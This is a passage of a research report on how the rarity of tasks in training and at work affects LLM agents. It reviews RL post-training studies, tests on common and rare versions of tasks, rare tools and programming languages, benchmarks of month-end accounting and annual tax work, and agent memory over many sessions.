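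These agents started with no knowledge of language or the world, unlike agents built on language models. Chan's team also compared reinforcement learning with ordinary supervised training on a simpler version of the object task. The two methods did about equally well on rare objects (66% and 64%), so the weakness was not specific to reinforcement learning.

Sampling every task equally often during training does not give every task equal influence on a language model. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, sampled programming, mathematics, a number puzzle and financial questions equally. They measured each task's gradient, which is the change to the model's weights computed from that task's examples. The squared size of the programming gradient was up to 15 times that of the mathematics gradient, although programming was among the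 tasks that improved least. In a mixture of mathematics tasks, the squared size of the gradient for basic arithmetic was up to 33 times that of the others. In most comparisons, the average score fell when the team sampled tasks with large gradients more often. They did not test a method for equalising the gradients, so their evidence that the imbalance exists is stronger than their evidence that it does harm.

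A task's actual share of training can also differ from the share the developer intended. GRPO, a training method used in several recent studies, compares each attempt's score with its group's average, so the model learns nothing from a group whose attempts all succeed or all fail. *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) reports that tasks with many such groups got much less than their intended share of the training batches. Its method corrects the shares and shifts training towards the weakest tasks, which raised the score on the worst of three puzzle tasks. The setting that gave the best score on the worst task gave a slightly lower average score than a milder setting.

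*Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling* (2026) takes a similar approach. It finds that equal practice gives easy tasks more training than they need and hard tasks too little. Its method focuses training on the tasks furthest from solved, which improves the worst results on a robotics benchmark. Methods like these target tasks the agent does poorly, whether or not those tasks are rare. They would help with a year-end close only after someone had built a practice version for the agent.

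Models can forget during reinforcement learning even if every task stays in the mixture. A model learns from tasks it sometimes solves and sometimes fails, and these tasks change as it improves. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect by training two fresh copies of a model on the successful answers saved from a training run, one in the original order and one in random order.

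Training in the original order caused more forgetting than training in a shuffled order in all six combinations of model and subject. In one programming test, the copy trained in the original order ended an average of 12.4 percentage points below its best earlier success rate on each problem, compared with 4.3 points for the shuffled copy. The original-order copy also solved fewer problems at least once in 64 attempts (71% against 78%). Mixing earlier successes back into the ordered training reduced forgetting in all six cases, by 0.8 to 6.9 points. The losses seemed to be mainly on problems that the model seldom solved. Each problem was as likely to come up as any other, so these were not rare tasks, but the result suggests that a model needs to keep practicing a task after it first gets it right.

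Other evidence suggests that reinforcement learning disturbs old skills less than supervised training does. In *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026), supervised training on mathematics changed a model's weights by 6.5 on a standard measure of distance, compared with 0.78 for reinforcement learning. The models trained by reinforcement learning also showed much less interference between tasks. These findings are compatible with the forgetting that Shen and colleagues measured, because a training method can interfere less than another and still make a model forget some of what it has learned.

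### Transfer to tasks outside the training set

No developer can train an agent on every firm's rare tasks, so it matters whether training on some tasks helps with others. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained agents with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters in five environments: a shopping website, a search tool, a crafting game, a simulated household and a grid world.

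Training on easier tasks carried over well to harder tasks in the same environment. The larger agent solved 17.4% of the harder shopping tasks before training and 77.5% after practising only on easier ones, compared with 81.4% after practising on the harder tasks themselves. Much less carried over to other environments. Agents improved by 15 to 79 percentage points in the environment they trained in, but by only 3.3 to 3.4 points on average in the others.

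Some training did harm. After practice in the grid world, the larger agent's score on the shopping site fell from 28.6 to 10.3. The grid world lists the available actions at every step, and Xi's team concluded that the agent had come to depend on the list. An agent that has always had such help could have similar trouble in an emergency, when the usual tools may be unavailable.

For the invoice agent, a year-end close in the same accounting software is more like a harder task in a familiar environment. Restoring a failed ordering system through an unfamiliar console is more like a task in a new environment, where these results give less reason for confidence. The comparison is loose because Xi's team sorted tasks by how often an untrained model solved them, not by how often they occur at work.

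Adding the missing environment to training seems to improve performance there with little loss in the old ones. When Xi and colleagues also trained the shopping agent on the crafting game, it matched an agent trained only on the game, and its shopping score fell only from 86.5 to 86.3. Over a sequence of five environments, forgetting was more noticeable in the household and search tasks.

When developers can't train an agent in the right environment, their choice of substitute may matter. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) finds that how well agents do in unfamiliar environments depends partly on how much information the training environment gives about its current state and how much planning its tasks require. A developer preparing an agent for recovery work might therefore get more from a detailed simulation of another company's systems than from thousands of short, simple exercises.

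## Tests of trained models on common and rare versions of a task

Researchers who test trained models usually compare scores on two versions of the same task, one common in public text and one rare. If the versions are equally difficult, a lower score on the rare one suggests that the model had too little practice on it. These tests can't show how well an agent handles a task that is common in public text but rare in its own work, such as the year-end close.

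### Matched pairs of simple tasks

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) built seven such pairs and tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on them. In each pair, the same short procedure solves both versions, with one detail changed. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on five of the pairs.

| Task | Common version | Accuracy | Rare version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort a list of words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
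| Decode a message | Letters shifted by 13 | 51% | Letters shifted by 2 | 2% |
| Form an acronym | First letter of each word | 76% | Second letter of each word | 3% |
| Apply a formula | (9/5)x + 32 | 33% | (7/5)x + 31 | 0% |
| Write in Pig Latin | Words end in "ay" | 39% | Words end in "uv" | 13% |

The common formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, while the rare one has no special use. People on internet forums often hide spoilers by shifting each letter 13 places along the alphabet. The researchers estimated that this cipher is about 60 times as common online as a shift of two. In a large collection of web text, they found about 150 times as many mentions of alphabetical order as of reverse alphabetical order.

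The team tested GPT-4 on all 25 possible shifts. It decoded at least half of the messages with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common in web text, but fewer than 3% with each of the other 22.

Unusual content lowered scores even on common tasks. With the 13-letter shift, GPT-4's accuracy was 51% when the hidden message was an ordinary sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. When reversing a list of words, it was right 97% of the time if the result was a likely sentence and 53% of the time if the result was an unlikely string of words. An invoice agent might also be more likely to misread an unusual amount than a typical one, although this experiment used only sentences.

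McCoy and colleagues asked the model for each answer without having it work through the steps first. They wanted to find out which version was harder for the model, not how well it could do with the best instructions. The low scores therefore don't show that GPT-4 was incapable of the rare tasks.

### Models that reason before answering

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was one of the first models trained with reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested an early version of o1 on five of the same types of task. The model scored about the same on the common and rare versions of each. On second-letter acronyms, it got 99.9% right, compared with 3% for GPT-4.

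A model that gets nearly everything right can't show much of a gap, so the team made two of the tasks harder. In the harder sorting test, every word began with "i", which forced the model to compare later letters. This time o1 did substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse. In the harder cipher test, o1 decoded shifts of 13 and 12 about equally well when the messages were ordinary sentences, but it did better with 13, the more common shift, when the messages were less probable.

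The o1 model also used far more tokens on the rare version of the cipher and acronym tasks, even where its accuracy was almost identical on both versions. On the other three types of task, it used about the same number of tokens for both versions. A firm might therefore first notice an unfamiliar task through a longer run or a larger bill. If the firm's harness limits the time or tokens an agent can use, rare tasks may also be more likely to hit the limit.

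### Rarely used tools

A tool call fails if the agent gets the tool's name or inputs wrong. *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) introduced CloudAPIBench, a set of 622 short programming tasks. In each task, the code stops just before a call to an Amazon or Microsoft cloud service, and the model has to write the call. The researchers grouped the calls by how often they appeared in The Stack v2, a large collection of public code.

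They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o with no documentation, with documentation for every call, and with documentation only when the model seemed to need it. The table shows what percentage of its calls were valid.

| Appearances in public code | No documentation | Always supplied | Supplied when needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 93.66% | 54.63% | 94.15% |
| 11 to 100 | 78.67% | 53.33% | 82.00% |
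| 10 or fewer | 38.58% | 47.94% | 55.43% |

The Stack v2 is only a proxy for GPT-4o's training data, but StarCoder2-15B, another model in the test, was trained on it. StarCoder2-15B showed the same pattern, with 88.78% of its calls valid in the most common group and 24.72% in the rarest.

Supplying documentation every time improved performance on rare calls but greatly reduced it on common ones. The researchers had set the search system to find the right page only half the time, and the wrong pages misled the model about calls it would otherwise have written correctly. The selective method looked up documentation only if the model's first attempt named a call that didn't exist or if the model gave the name a low probability. This preserved the scores on common calls and gave the best result on rare ones.

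Rare calls became much easier when the right documentation page was always available. StarCoder2-3B, a small model, wrote valid calls in 41.80% of all tasks without documentation, 53.22% with a general description of what each call does, and 86.82% with a list of each call's exact inputs.

Jain's team did not break down the 86.82% by call frequency, but their other percentages imply that 267 of the 622 tasks used rare calls. Even if the small model got every other task right, it must have written at least 69% of the rare calls correctly, compared with 12% before. Most of its earlier failures on rare calls therefore came from missing information rather than from difficulty writing complicated calls.

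Some of the rare calls were also new. A model can't have learned a call that Amazon released after the model's training ended, however popular the call later became. New and obscure calls affect an agent in the same way, but later models may become familiar with the new calls and may still not know the obscure ones.

*Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests whole plans rather than the single calls tested in CloudAPIBench. It uses 996 tasks in satellite image analysis, such as assessing flood damage. Agents of six designs listed the tools they would use. The score, from 0 to 1, reflects how many of the necessary tools a plan included and how many of its main tools were correct. The paper defines rare tools as the 20 that occurred least often in the correct answers, each no more than eight times.

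| Agent design | No rare tools (926 tasks) | One rare tool (68 tasks) | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 0.377 | 0.332 | 12% |
| Plan&Execute | 0.431 | 0.384 | 11% |
| EarthAgent | 0.637 | 0.569 | 11% |
| Debate | 0.571 | 0.534 | 7% |
| Chain of thought | 0.425 | 0.341 | 20% |
| AFlow | 0.446 | 0.306 | 31% |

All six designs did worse when the correct plan included a rare tool. Only two tasks needed more than one rare tool, too few to draw conclusions from. The 68 tasks with one rare tool are also a small sample, and Li and colleagues did not match the tasks with and without rare tools for difficulty.

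The tools were rare in the benchmark's answers, but some of them, such as those for translating text and reading a database, are unlikely to be rare in training data. Only five correct plans included the database tool, yet the ReAct design used it 565 times. Some of the drop may therefore reflect how the agents chose among familiar tools.

AFlow, which had the largest drop, develops a fixed workflow by automated search on a few sample tasks. It put the same four image-preparation steps into essentially every plan. A harness tuned on typical tasks may have trouble with unusual ones for the same reason, but one design's large drop is weak evidence for this.

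### Rare facts, words and numbers

Rarity affects factual questions too. Kandpal and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models that have encountered information related to a question only a few times do poorly on it. In *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026) looked up relevant documents in the training data of Pythia-12B, an older open model, and showed them to the model along with the question. This substantially improved answers to questions with few related documents. The model had trained on those documents but often couldn't recall their contents. Because Pythia-12B is older, the size of the improvement may not carry over to current models.

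Grammar is an exception. In *Word Frequency Does Not Predict Grammatical Knowledge in Language Models*, Yu, Sie and colleagues (2020) tested whether three early models could match verbs and pronouns to hundreds of different nouns, as in "the cat walks" and "the cats walk". A noun's frequency explained at most 0.1% of the variation in performance. Nouns that appeared about a hundred times in the text did no worse, on the whole, than those that appeared a million times.

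A test of arithmetic had the opposite result. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) asked a model with 6 billion parameters to multiply pairs of numbers. Given two worked examples, the model was 78 percentage points more accurate when the first number was among the most frequent tenth in the training data than when it was among the least frequent tenth. Even the least frequent numbers had appeared millions of times in that data.

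The difference may depend on whether the model has learned a general rule. Nearly all English nouns follow the same agreement rules, so a model that has learned them needs few examples of a new noun. The model in the arithmetic test got only 36% of multiplication problems right and had clearly not learned a reliable method. It got 88% of addition problems right, and there the gap between frequent and infrequent numbers was much smaller, at 17 points. On this view, an invoice from a new supplier should give an agent little trouble, because the usual rules for entering it apply. The agent can't work out the name of an obscure software setting from a rule, so it must either have learned the name already or look it up.

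### Little-used programming languages

Recent agents can often work out an unfamiliar task by experimenting. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave six coding agents the same 80 short problems in each of four languages that hardly anyone uses. One, Brainfuck, has only eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change their contents. In another, Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. The agents could run their programs as often as they liked and had three chances to pass a set of hidden tests.

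The average share of problems solved ranged from 11.3% for Kimi K2.5 to 99.7% for GPT-5.4 on its highest reasoning setting. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 24.7%. Yet all six models scored between 73% and 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark of real problems from popular Python projects. A firm comparing them on that benchmark would have had little warning of how differently they handle unfamiliar work.

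An earlier test, *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026), suggested that even the best models could barely program in these languages. It gave models the problems and the language's documentation, but not an agent's workspace. The top models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript but no more than 11.2% in any of the little-used languages. GPT-5.4 solved all 80 Whitespace problems when it worked as an agent, but none in the earlier test under any of five prompting methods, three of which allowed up to five attempts with error messages.

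The two strongest agents often avoided writing Brainfuck, the unfamiliar language, by hand. They wrote a Python program to generate the Brainfuck code and corrected the Python until the output worked, which replaced a rare task with a common one. On one problem, Opus 4.6 failed with 1,884 characters of handwritten Brainfuck, then passed with 24,500 characters generated by its Python program. When Sharma and colleagues prohibited this method, the number of Brainfuck problems solved fell from 64 to 27 for Opus 4.6 and from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4.

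Written advice on the method, based on the strongest agents' work, made little difference to weaker agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still solved 12 of the 80 Brainfuck problems, and GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 8. With a small library of working Python helper code, Sonnet solved 64 and GPT-5.4 mini solved 53. Haiku 4.5 solved no more than 7 with either kind of help. For a rare task, a tested script may likewise help some agents more than a written procedure.

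This experiment was easier than most rare tasks at work in two ways. Each agent did all 80 problems in one session and could reuse its own files, so it had had a lot of practice by the later problems, whereas a firm's recovery procedure may come up once, with nothing similar before it. The agents could also fail privately as many times as they needed, because a broken Brainfuck program does no harm. An agent restoring a live ordering system could lose orders on its first bad attempt, unless it had a copy of the system to practise on.

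*Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) also found that agents can work in uncommon languages. It describes 34 chess engines that coding agents built in languages ranging from Python to COBOL, Assembly and the typesetting language LaTeX. The agents succeeded in every category of language, although one of the Brainfuck engines was only partly written in Brainfuck. These finished engines show what agents can do, but are less informative about how often agents would fail.

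*The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026), which tested five models on four programming languages, found that agents can still use far more tokens on the less common ones. Some of the extra tokens went to useful work, such as writing a first version in Python and then translating it. Others went to struggling with the language's syntax without improving the solution. o1 similarly spent extra effort on rare ciphers, but these agents could run and test their work.

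### Whether the rare versions are simply harder

The tests with Brainfuck and similar languages can't separate rarity from difficulty, because the languages' inventors made them awkward on purpose, as Sharma and Chopra acknowledge. The perfect scores in Python show that the problems are easy enough, but not that these languages are as easy to write as Python.

An agent can also do better on the rarer of two languages. Sharma and Chopra counted 2,028 GitHub projects labelled Brainfuck and 125 labelled Whitespace. Yet Sonnet 4.6, working as an agent, solved every Whitespace problem and 15% of the Brainfuck ones. The design of the language evidently mattered more than the difference in frequency.

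*No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) partly avoids this problem by using languages designed for practical work. Four models did well in Python and Java, and in several cases about as well in less common languages such as R, Lua and Julia. Popularity alone did not explain which languages they struggled with. Results were very different in Gleam and MoonBit, two newer languages with almost no public code. Similarity to a common language may help a model with a less common one, so the amount of directly relevant training data isn't the only thing that matters.

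*CreativityBench* (2026) tested models on finding unconventional uses for objects. The models did better when the right answer was a fairly common improvised use than when it was a rare one. Difficulty is also hard to rule out as the explanation here, because people might well find the rare uses harder to think of too.

The matched pairs from 2023 control for difficulty much better, and the cipher is the most convincing case. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1, 2% with a shift of 2 and 76% with a shift of 3. If larger shifts were harder, accuracy on a shift of 2 would fall between the other two. The pattern fits how often each shift appears in web text, and no obvious measure of difficulty would produce it. Frequency doesn't explain every result, because a shift of 13 is the most common and GPT-4 did worse on it than on shifts of 1 and 3.

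GPT-4 scored 80% when sorting numbers from largest to smallest and 82% when sorting them from smallest to largest, two orders that appear about equally often in web text. The similar scores suggest that sorting words in reverse order isn't harder simply because it is backwards.

McCoy and colleagues also considered whether the rare versions were harder because their answers were less likely pieces of text. For acronyms, they chose inputs so that both versions had the same answers. They did the same for the two formulas in a second experiment, where GPT-4 scored 44% on the common formula, a temperature conversion, and 0% on the rare one.

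A gap can also arise because the common version is too easy. Web pages often give a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, so a model may recall some of the answers without calculating them. In that case, the low score on the rare formula is the better measure of the model's arithmetic. Judging an agent by its routine work can mislead in the same way, because a good record on familiar invoices could come partly from remembered patterns that won't help with an unfamiliar task.

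Matched pairs can't fully establish what causes the gap, because the testers did not control what the models trained on. People may seldom write about a task because it is awkward, and that awkwardness may also make it harder for the model. The training experiments by Huang and colleagues rule this out by varying only how often a task appeared in training, but they used much smaller models. Together, the two kinds of evidence make a good case that rarity in training lowered the performance of models up to about 2024.

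The case is weaker for the agents of 2026. They have solved many rare tasks that earlier models failed, and the tests that still show large gaps mostly use languages that are both rare and difficult. Researchers could separate the effect of rarity from that of difficulty with matched pairs of office tasks. For example, they could ask an agent to close the same set of accounts for a year that ends in December and for one that ends in May. The steps would be almost identical, but far more of the public examples would describe the December close.

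## Benchmarks of monthly and annual office work

*Periodic work* recurs on a calendar schedule, like a monthly close, an annual tax return or a yearly renewal. Several benchmarks test models on such work, mostly in accounting and tax. Models do worse on parts of it than on daily bookkeeping. However, these benchmarks were not designed to study rarity, and periodic tasks differ from daily ones in other ways that could explain the lower scores.

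### What closing the books involves

A company's daily records mainly show what it has billed and paid. At the end of each month, accountants *close the books*. They adjust the records to show what the company earned and spent that month, check them against other evidence, and lock the month's records against changes. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists agents for many of the steps, including calculating accruals, running depreciation, reviewing account balances and matching invoices between companies in the same group.

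An *accrual* records a cost before the bill arrives. Suppose the hypothetical firm uses $3,000 of electricity in December and gets the bill in January. In the December close, the firm records the expense and a matching debt. It reverses that entry in January so that posting the bill doesn't count the same electricity twice. If nobody reverses it, January's expenses will be $3,000 too high even though the agent posted the bill correctly.

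A *deferral* spreads a payment over the months it covers, so $12,000 for a year of insurance becomes an expense of $1,000 a month. *Depreciation* spreads the cost of equipment over its useful life. *Reconciliation* compares two records of the same thing, such as the firm's cash account and its bank statement, and explains every difference. Each monthly close starts from the previous month's balances, so an uncaught error carries forward.

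### Tests of the monthly close

AccountingBench, which the New York research group Penrose published in July 2025, tests agents on the whole process, using one year of a real business's finances, according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)*. The agents' balances were within about 1% of a certified accountant's after the first month, but more than 15% off later in the year.

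Rarity does not explain that decline well, because an agent has closed the books more often by the end of the year than at the start. Errors carried forward from earlier months are a more likely cause. The models tested are well over a year old, and nobody appears to have published a rerun with 2026 models. *Claude is my accountant now* (2026) describes a similar trial, but on a business with only about $20,000 in annual revenue.

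DualEntry, which sells accounting software, reported a large gap between scores on daily and month-end work. Its *The 2026 Accounting AI Benchmark* has 101 questions in eight categories, and a program marks each answer right or wrong. *Claude Opus 4.7 Dethrones GPT-5.4 on Accounting AI Benchmark* (Nestares, 2026) gives the April scores for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in four of the categories. The last column of the table converts the percentages back into numbers of questions.

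| Category | Questions | Score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction classification | 13 | 92% | 12 |
| Journal entries | 13 | 92% | 12 |
| Financial reporting | 13 | 62% | 8 |
| Month-end close | 12 | 50% | 6 |

The figures are consistent with the number of questions, but that number is very small. Six correct answers out of 12 are compatible with a true success rate from about 21% to 79%. Nestares, a co-founder of DualEntry, writes that all ten models he tested showed the same pattern, but he gives category scores only for Opus 4.7.

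The close questions cover accruals, deferrals, depreciation and reversals separately, so no model had to complete a whole close. The length of a real close therefore can't explain the gap, but the individual questions may still have needed more steps or more judgement than the journal entries.

DualEntry has a commercial interest in the result. *AI Accounting Benchmark* (Chun, 2026) argues that models need validation controls before they can run financial operations, and DualEntry's software provides such controls. The scores have also changed in ways the company hasn't explained. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.6% overall in the spring but 80.2% in August. *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting* (Abaza, 2026) reports the August results for 42 models, with Grok 4.5 highest at 84.2%. It gives no new scores for the close, so the 50% figure may be out of date.

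*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. Mercor built the benchmark with Ramp, which has its own accounting agent. The benchmark has 160 tasks set at ten invented companies, each at a month-end close. Accounting experts wrote the tasks and a grading checklist for each one. In a typical task, the agent must find and read seven or eight files. The table shows the average percentage of checklist items that the five highest-scoring models met in July 2026.

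| Model | Data entry | Reconciliation | Variance analysis | Schedules and accruals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.6% | 59.4% | 56.8% | 51.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 57.9% | 52.8% | 57.2% | 46.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.4% | 55.3% | 50.2% | 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.7% | 53.2% | 51.9% | 38.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 50.0% | 44.1% | 51.7% | 31.0% |

The nine models tested averaged 44% on data entry, 35% on schedules and accruals, and 46% on reconciliation. The last two are regular parts of the month-end close. If models struggled with month-end work mainly because it comes up less often, they should have scored lower on reconciliation than on data entry too.

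Schedules and accruals also required slightly fewer files than data entry (7.0 against 8.0 on average) and had fewer checklist items, so by those measures they weren't longer tasks. Benchek and colleagues attribute the low scores to how much judgement and how many reasoning steps the tasks require. In one failure, Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted.

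No model got more than 2.6% of the tasks entirely right in all eight attempts, or more than 21.5% entirely right in at least one. These scores probably understate performance on ordinary work, because Mercor chose tasks on which three earlier models had done badly. Raising the spending limit from $1 to $50 a task increased the share of checklist items that Fable 5 met from 11.8% to 55.2%, so a limit high enough for processing invoices could be too low for closing the books.

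*FinBalance* (2026) tests whether models can read a set of source documents, write the journal entries, and produce a balance sheet. The best of six models got 46% of the balance sheets exactly right. The benchmark also calculates a balance sheet from each model's own entries, and this did not always match the one the model produced. A reviewer who checked only the entries could therefore miss an error in the final report.

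### Longer workflows and missed closes

*Finch* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 172 finance and accounting tasks, including 26 in planning and budgeting. Many of the tasks came from the emails and spreadsheets of Enron, the US energy company that collapsed in 2001. For some, a language model compared successive versions of a spreadsheet to infer what the employee had been trying to do, and experts then turned the result into a task. Human judges passed 38.4% of the results from GPT 5.1 Pro, a model from late 2025.

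In *Finch*, GPT 5.1 Pro failed more often on longer workflows. It passed 48.6% of workflows with one task, about 42% with two, 33.3% with three, and 5.6% (one out of 18) with four or more. Dong's team also found that data entry and formatting were among the hardest types of work, partly because the spreadsheets were large and irregular. In DualEntry's results, by contrast, routine entries were the easy part. Routine work in messy real files can therefore be harder than month-end questions with neat inputs.

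*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) presents EnterpriseArena, a simulation that tests whether an agent chooses to close the books at all. The agent runs the finances of a lending company for 132 months. Each month it can close the books, try to raise money, or do nothing. If it closes the books, the simulator does all the accounting and gives the agent up-to-date statements. Otherwise, the agent has to rely on old reports and scattered raw records. The run ends early if the company's cash falls below zero.

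Two experienced finance professionals used 94.3% of their actions to close the books, and the company survived in all their runs. The 11 models used an average of 12.5% of their actions to close the books. The published average of 19.3% includes the humans. Han, Qian and colleagues report that the company survived in 16% of the models' runs, but the survival rates they give for each model average 19%.

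On average, the models did nothing in about 81% of their actions, so they weren't neglecting to close the books because they were busy raising money. GPT-5.4 looked around in the first month, then took almost no action until the cash ran out. In a real firm, a calendar reminder could prevent much of this neglect, but it wouldn't help an agent that couldn't do the accounting.

Closing the books more often doesn't fully explain survival. Claude Haiku 4.5 closed the books in 26.4% of its actions and survived in one run out of five, while the small model Qwen3.5-9B closed them in 28.1% and survived in four out of five. The humans and Qwen3.5-9B also built a large cash reserve before conditions worsened. The models are old or small by current standards, so newer ones may do much better.

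### Annual tax returns and changes in the rules

Tax returns are a good test of annual work because every line has a correct answer. *TaxCalcBench* (2025), from the tax software company Column Tax, contains 51 US test cases with their correct returns. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) used the benchmark in October to test recent models on the rules for the 2025 tax year. A return counted as correct only if every line was right.

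| Model | Working from the instructions | Also using web search | Writing and correcting a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38% | 66% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 64% | 95% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 48% | 92.5% |

In the last column, the model wrote a program from the official forms and instructions, ran it on sample returns, and corrected its mistakes. The researchers then tested the program on returns the model hadn't seen. Judging by the percentages, this test probably used 40 returns and the other two used 50, but ten returns are too few to explain the difference in scores. Like the coding agents that wrote Python to generate an unfamiliar language, these models did better when they turned the job into ordinary programming.

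A perfect score does not rule out errors on unusual returns. The test cases exercised 93% of the lines on the 2025 forms but only 73% of the branches, which are the alternative calculations for different circumstances. Separately, the researchers compared 50 randomly chosen calculations by Opus 5.5 with a human-written reference version. They proved that 43 were equivalent and found that seven gave different answers for some inputs. Six of these differences came from errors by Opus and one from an error in the reference version, which gave certain widowed taxpayers a $400,000 benefit instead of $200,000.

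Annual work is also difficult because the rules or software may have changed since the task was last done, or since the model was trained. In 2024, most taxpayers could deduct up to $10,000 of state and local taxes. For 2025, the limit is $40,000, and it falls gradually to $10,000 as income rises above $500,000. An agent that reused a correct 2024 program for 2025 returns would get some of them wrong.

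The results for the two years suggest that new rules can make models less accurate, although other differences make the comparison uncertain. When models wrote the program in a single pass, Opus 5.5 got 92.2% of returns right under the 2024 rules and 52.5% under the 2025 rules. GPT-6 fell from 100% to 95%, and GPT-5.5 from 29.4% to 17.5%. The models had each year's forms and instructions, so they weren't relying only on memory from training.

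However, an error on one line can make many returns wrong. In one of the 2024 tests, GPT-5.5 got only 35.3% of returns right, mainly because it miscalculated the refund line, which made every return with a refund wrong. A few mistakes could also explain the fall in Opus 5.5's score. After Opus 5.5 corrected its program using sample returns, it scored higher on 2025 than on 2024 (95% against 76.5%). A firm could do the same before each tax season by running last year's program on a few sample returns that an accountant has prepared under the new rules.

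There is less evidence on other annual work. *AuditBench* combines real financial tables with invented transactions and tests whether models can find errors and identify the accounting standards those errors violate. In September 2025, ICAEW's *Testing Gen AI platforms* suggested that nobody had yet made the case for using chatbots to identify the risk of serious errors in a company's accounts. Annual enrolment in employee benefits appears to have no benchmark of its own.

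### Keeping information from one month to the next

An agent doing periodic work may also need information from months earlier, such as why an accountant approved an unusual accrual in March. Most agents keep this information in a memory outside the model. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) tested ten kinds of memory over 50 sessions of invented conversations about subjects such as project decisions and household budgets.

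Researchers measured four problems with agents' memory. The memory can lose details when it summarises old records. The agent may keep the right record but fail to find it among similar ones, as might happen with 12 monthly accruals for electricity. After a fact changes, the agent may still use the old version. Replacing the model that maintains the memory can also cause the memory to lose stored facts.

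The table shows results for five of the memories when the small model GPT-6 Luna maintained and read them. The third column is the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, on facts still in the memory.

| Type of memory | Facts lost | Fall in accuracy on stored facts | Changed facts answered with an old value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search over the original records | 0% | 37 | 54% |
| Notes the model manages itself | 9% | 3 | 6% |
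| Running summary | 56% | 21 | 13% |
| Memory that merges older notes | 97% | 17 | 4% |
| SimpleMem, which extracts and searches facts | 0% | 11 | 9% |

Keeping every record prevented loss, but the agent often found the wrong record or an outdated one. Summaries usually gave the latest value of a fact that had changed, but lost many facts that hadn't. Replacing the model partway through made the running summary lose another 24% of its stored facts but didn't affect the searchable records.

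Good design can avoid most of these losses, at least over 50 sessions. When Haiku 5.5, the successor to Claude Haiku 4.5, managed its own notes, the loss was at most 4% on all four measures. But the main tests used direct questions about each fact. Accuracy fell when Zhu's team gave the agent a task that depended on a fact without mentioning it, such as writing an email to "my gym". Most of the failed replies still looked complete, and the agent asked the user for the missing information in only a minority of them.

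An agent that starts one session each working day would reach 50 sessions in ten weeks, while an annual task recurs after about 250. Some of the team's other experiments ran for 200 sessions, which is closer to a year. A firm's accounting software can also record which accruals to reverse, and a checklist can list who must approve them, so the agent doesn't have to remember everything. Its memory matters most for reasons and exceptions that nobody recorded in either place.

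### Separating rarity from length

These benchmarks are hard to interpret mainly because a close is usually longer than a daily entry and its parts depend on one another. Suppose an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, whatever the task, and one wrong step ruins the result. It would complete a five-step entry about 90% of the time and a 50-step close about 36% of the time. The gap would be 54 percentage points even though rarity had no effect.

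Small changes to existing tests could rule out some explanations. For example, Penrose could give agents the accountant's correct balances at the start of every month. If the agents' work stayed within 1% for the whole year, carried-over errors would explain the later divergence. If it still got worse, the agents' memory or a change in the business would be a more likely cause.

To isolate the effect of rarity, researchers could invent two procedures for dividing costs between departments, with the same number of steps, files and exceptions. In half of the simulated companies, the agent would use the first procedure every day and the second once a year, and in the other half it would do the reverse. Differences in difficulty between the two procedures would then average out. Each procedure would need a short version and a long one, and the final test would use the same cases in every company.

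The following results are invented to show how to read such an experiment.

| | Short version | Long version |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure used daily | 95% | 60% |
| Procedure used annually | 85% | 50% |

Here, rarity lowers success by ten points and length lowers it by 35. If both rows were the same, length alone would explain the gap between a daily entry and an annual close. If the annual procedure did worse only in its long version, rarity would matter mainly by making long tasks harder. Reliably detecting a fall from 95% to 85% would take roughly 140 independent runs of each kind.

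This design measures how often the agent has used a procedure at work. To measure the effect of training, researchers would also have to train copies of a model on each procedure at different frequencies, as Huang and colleagues did with their invented tasks. In another set of runs, they could change one rule just before the final test. The agent that used the procedure daily might then do worse than the one that used it annually, because its memory would contain far more examples of the old rule.

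## Incidents when automated systems met unusual operations

An experiment like that could isolate the effect of rarity, but it takes reports of real incidents to show how a failure unfolds in a system that people depend on. The best-documented recent case involves driverless taxis. These taxis pass uncertain situations to a person, as many agents do, although they are not language-model agents.

### Waymo in the San Francisco blackout

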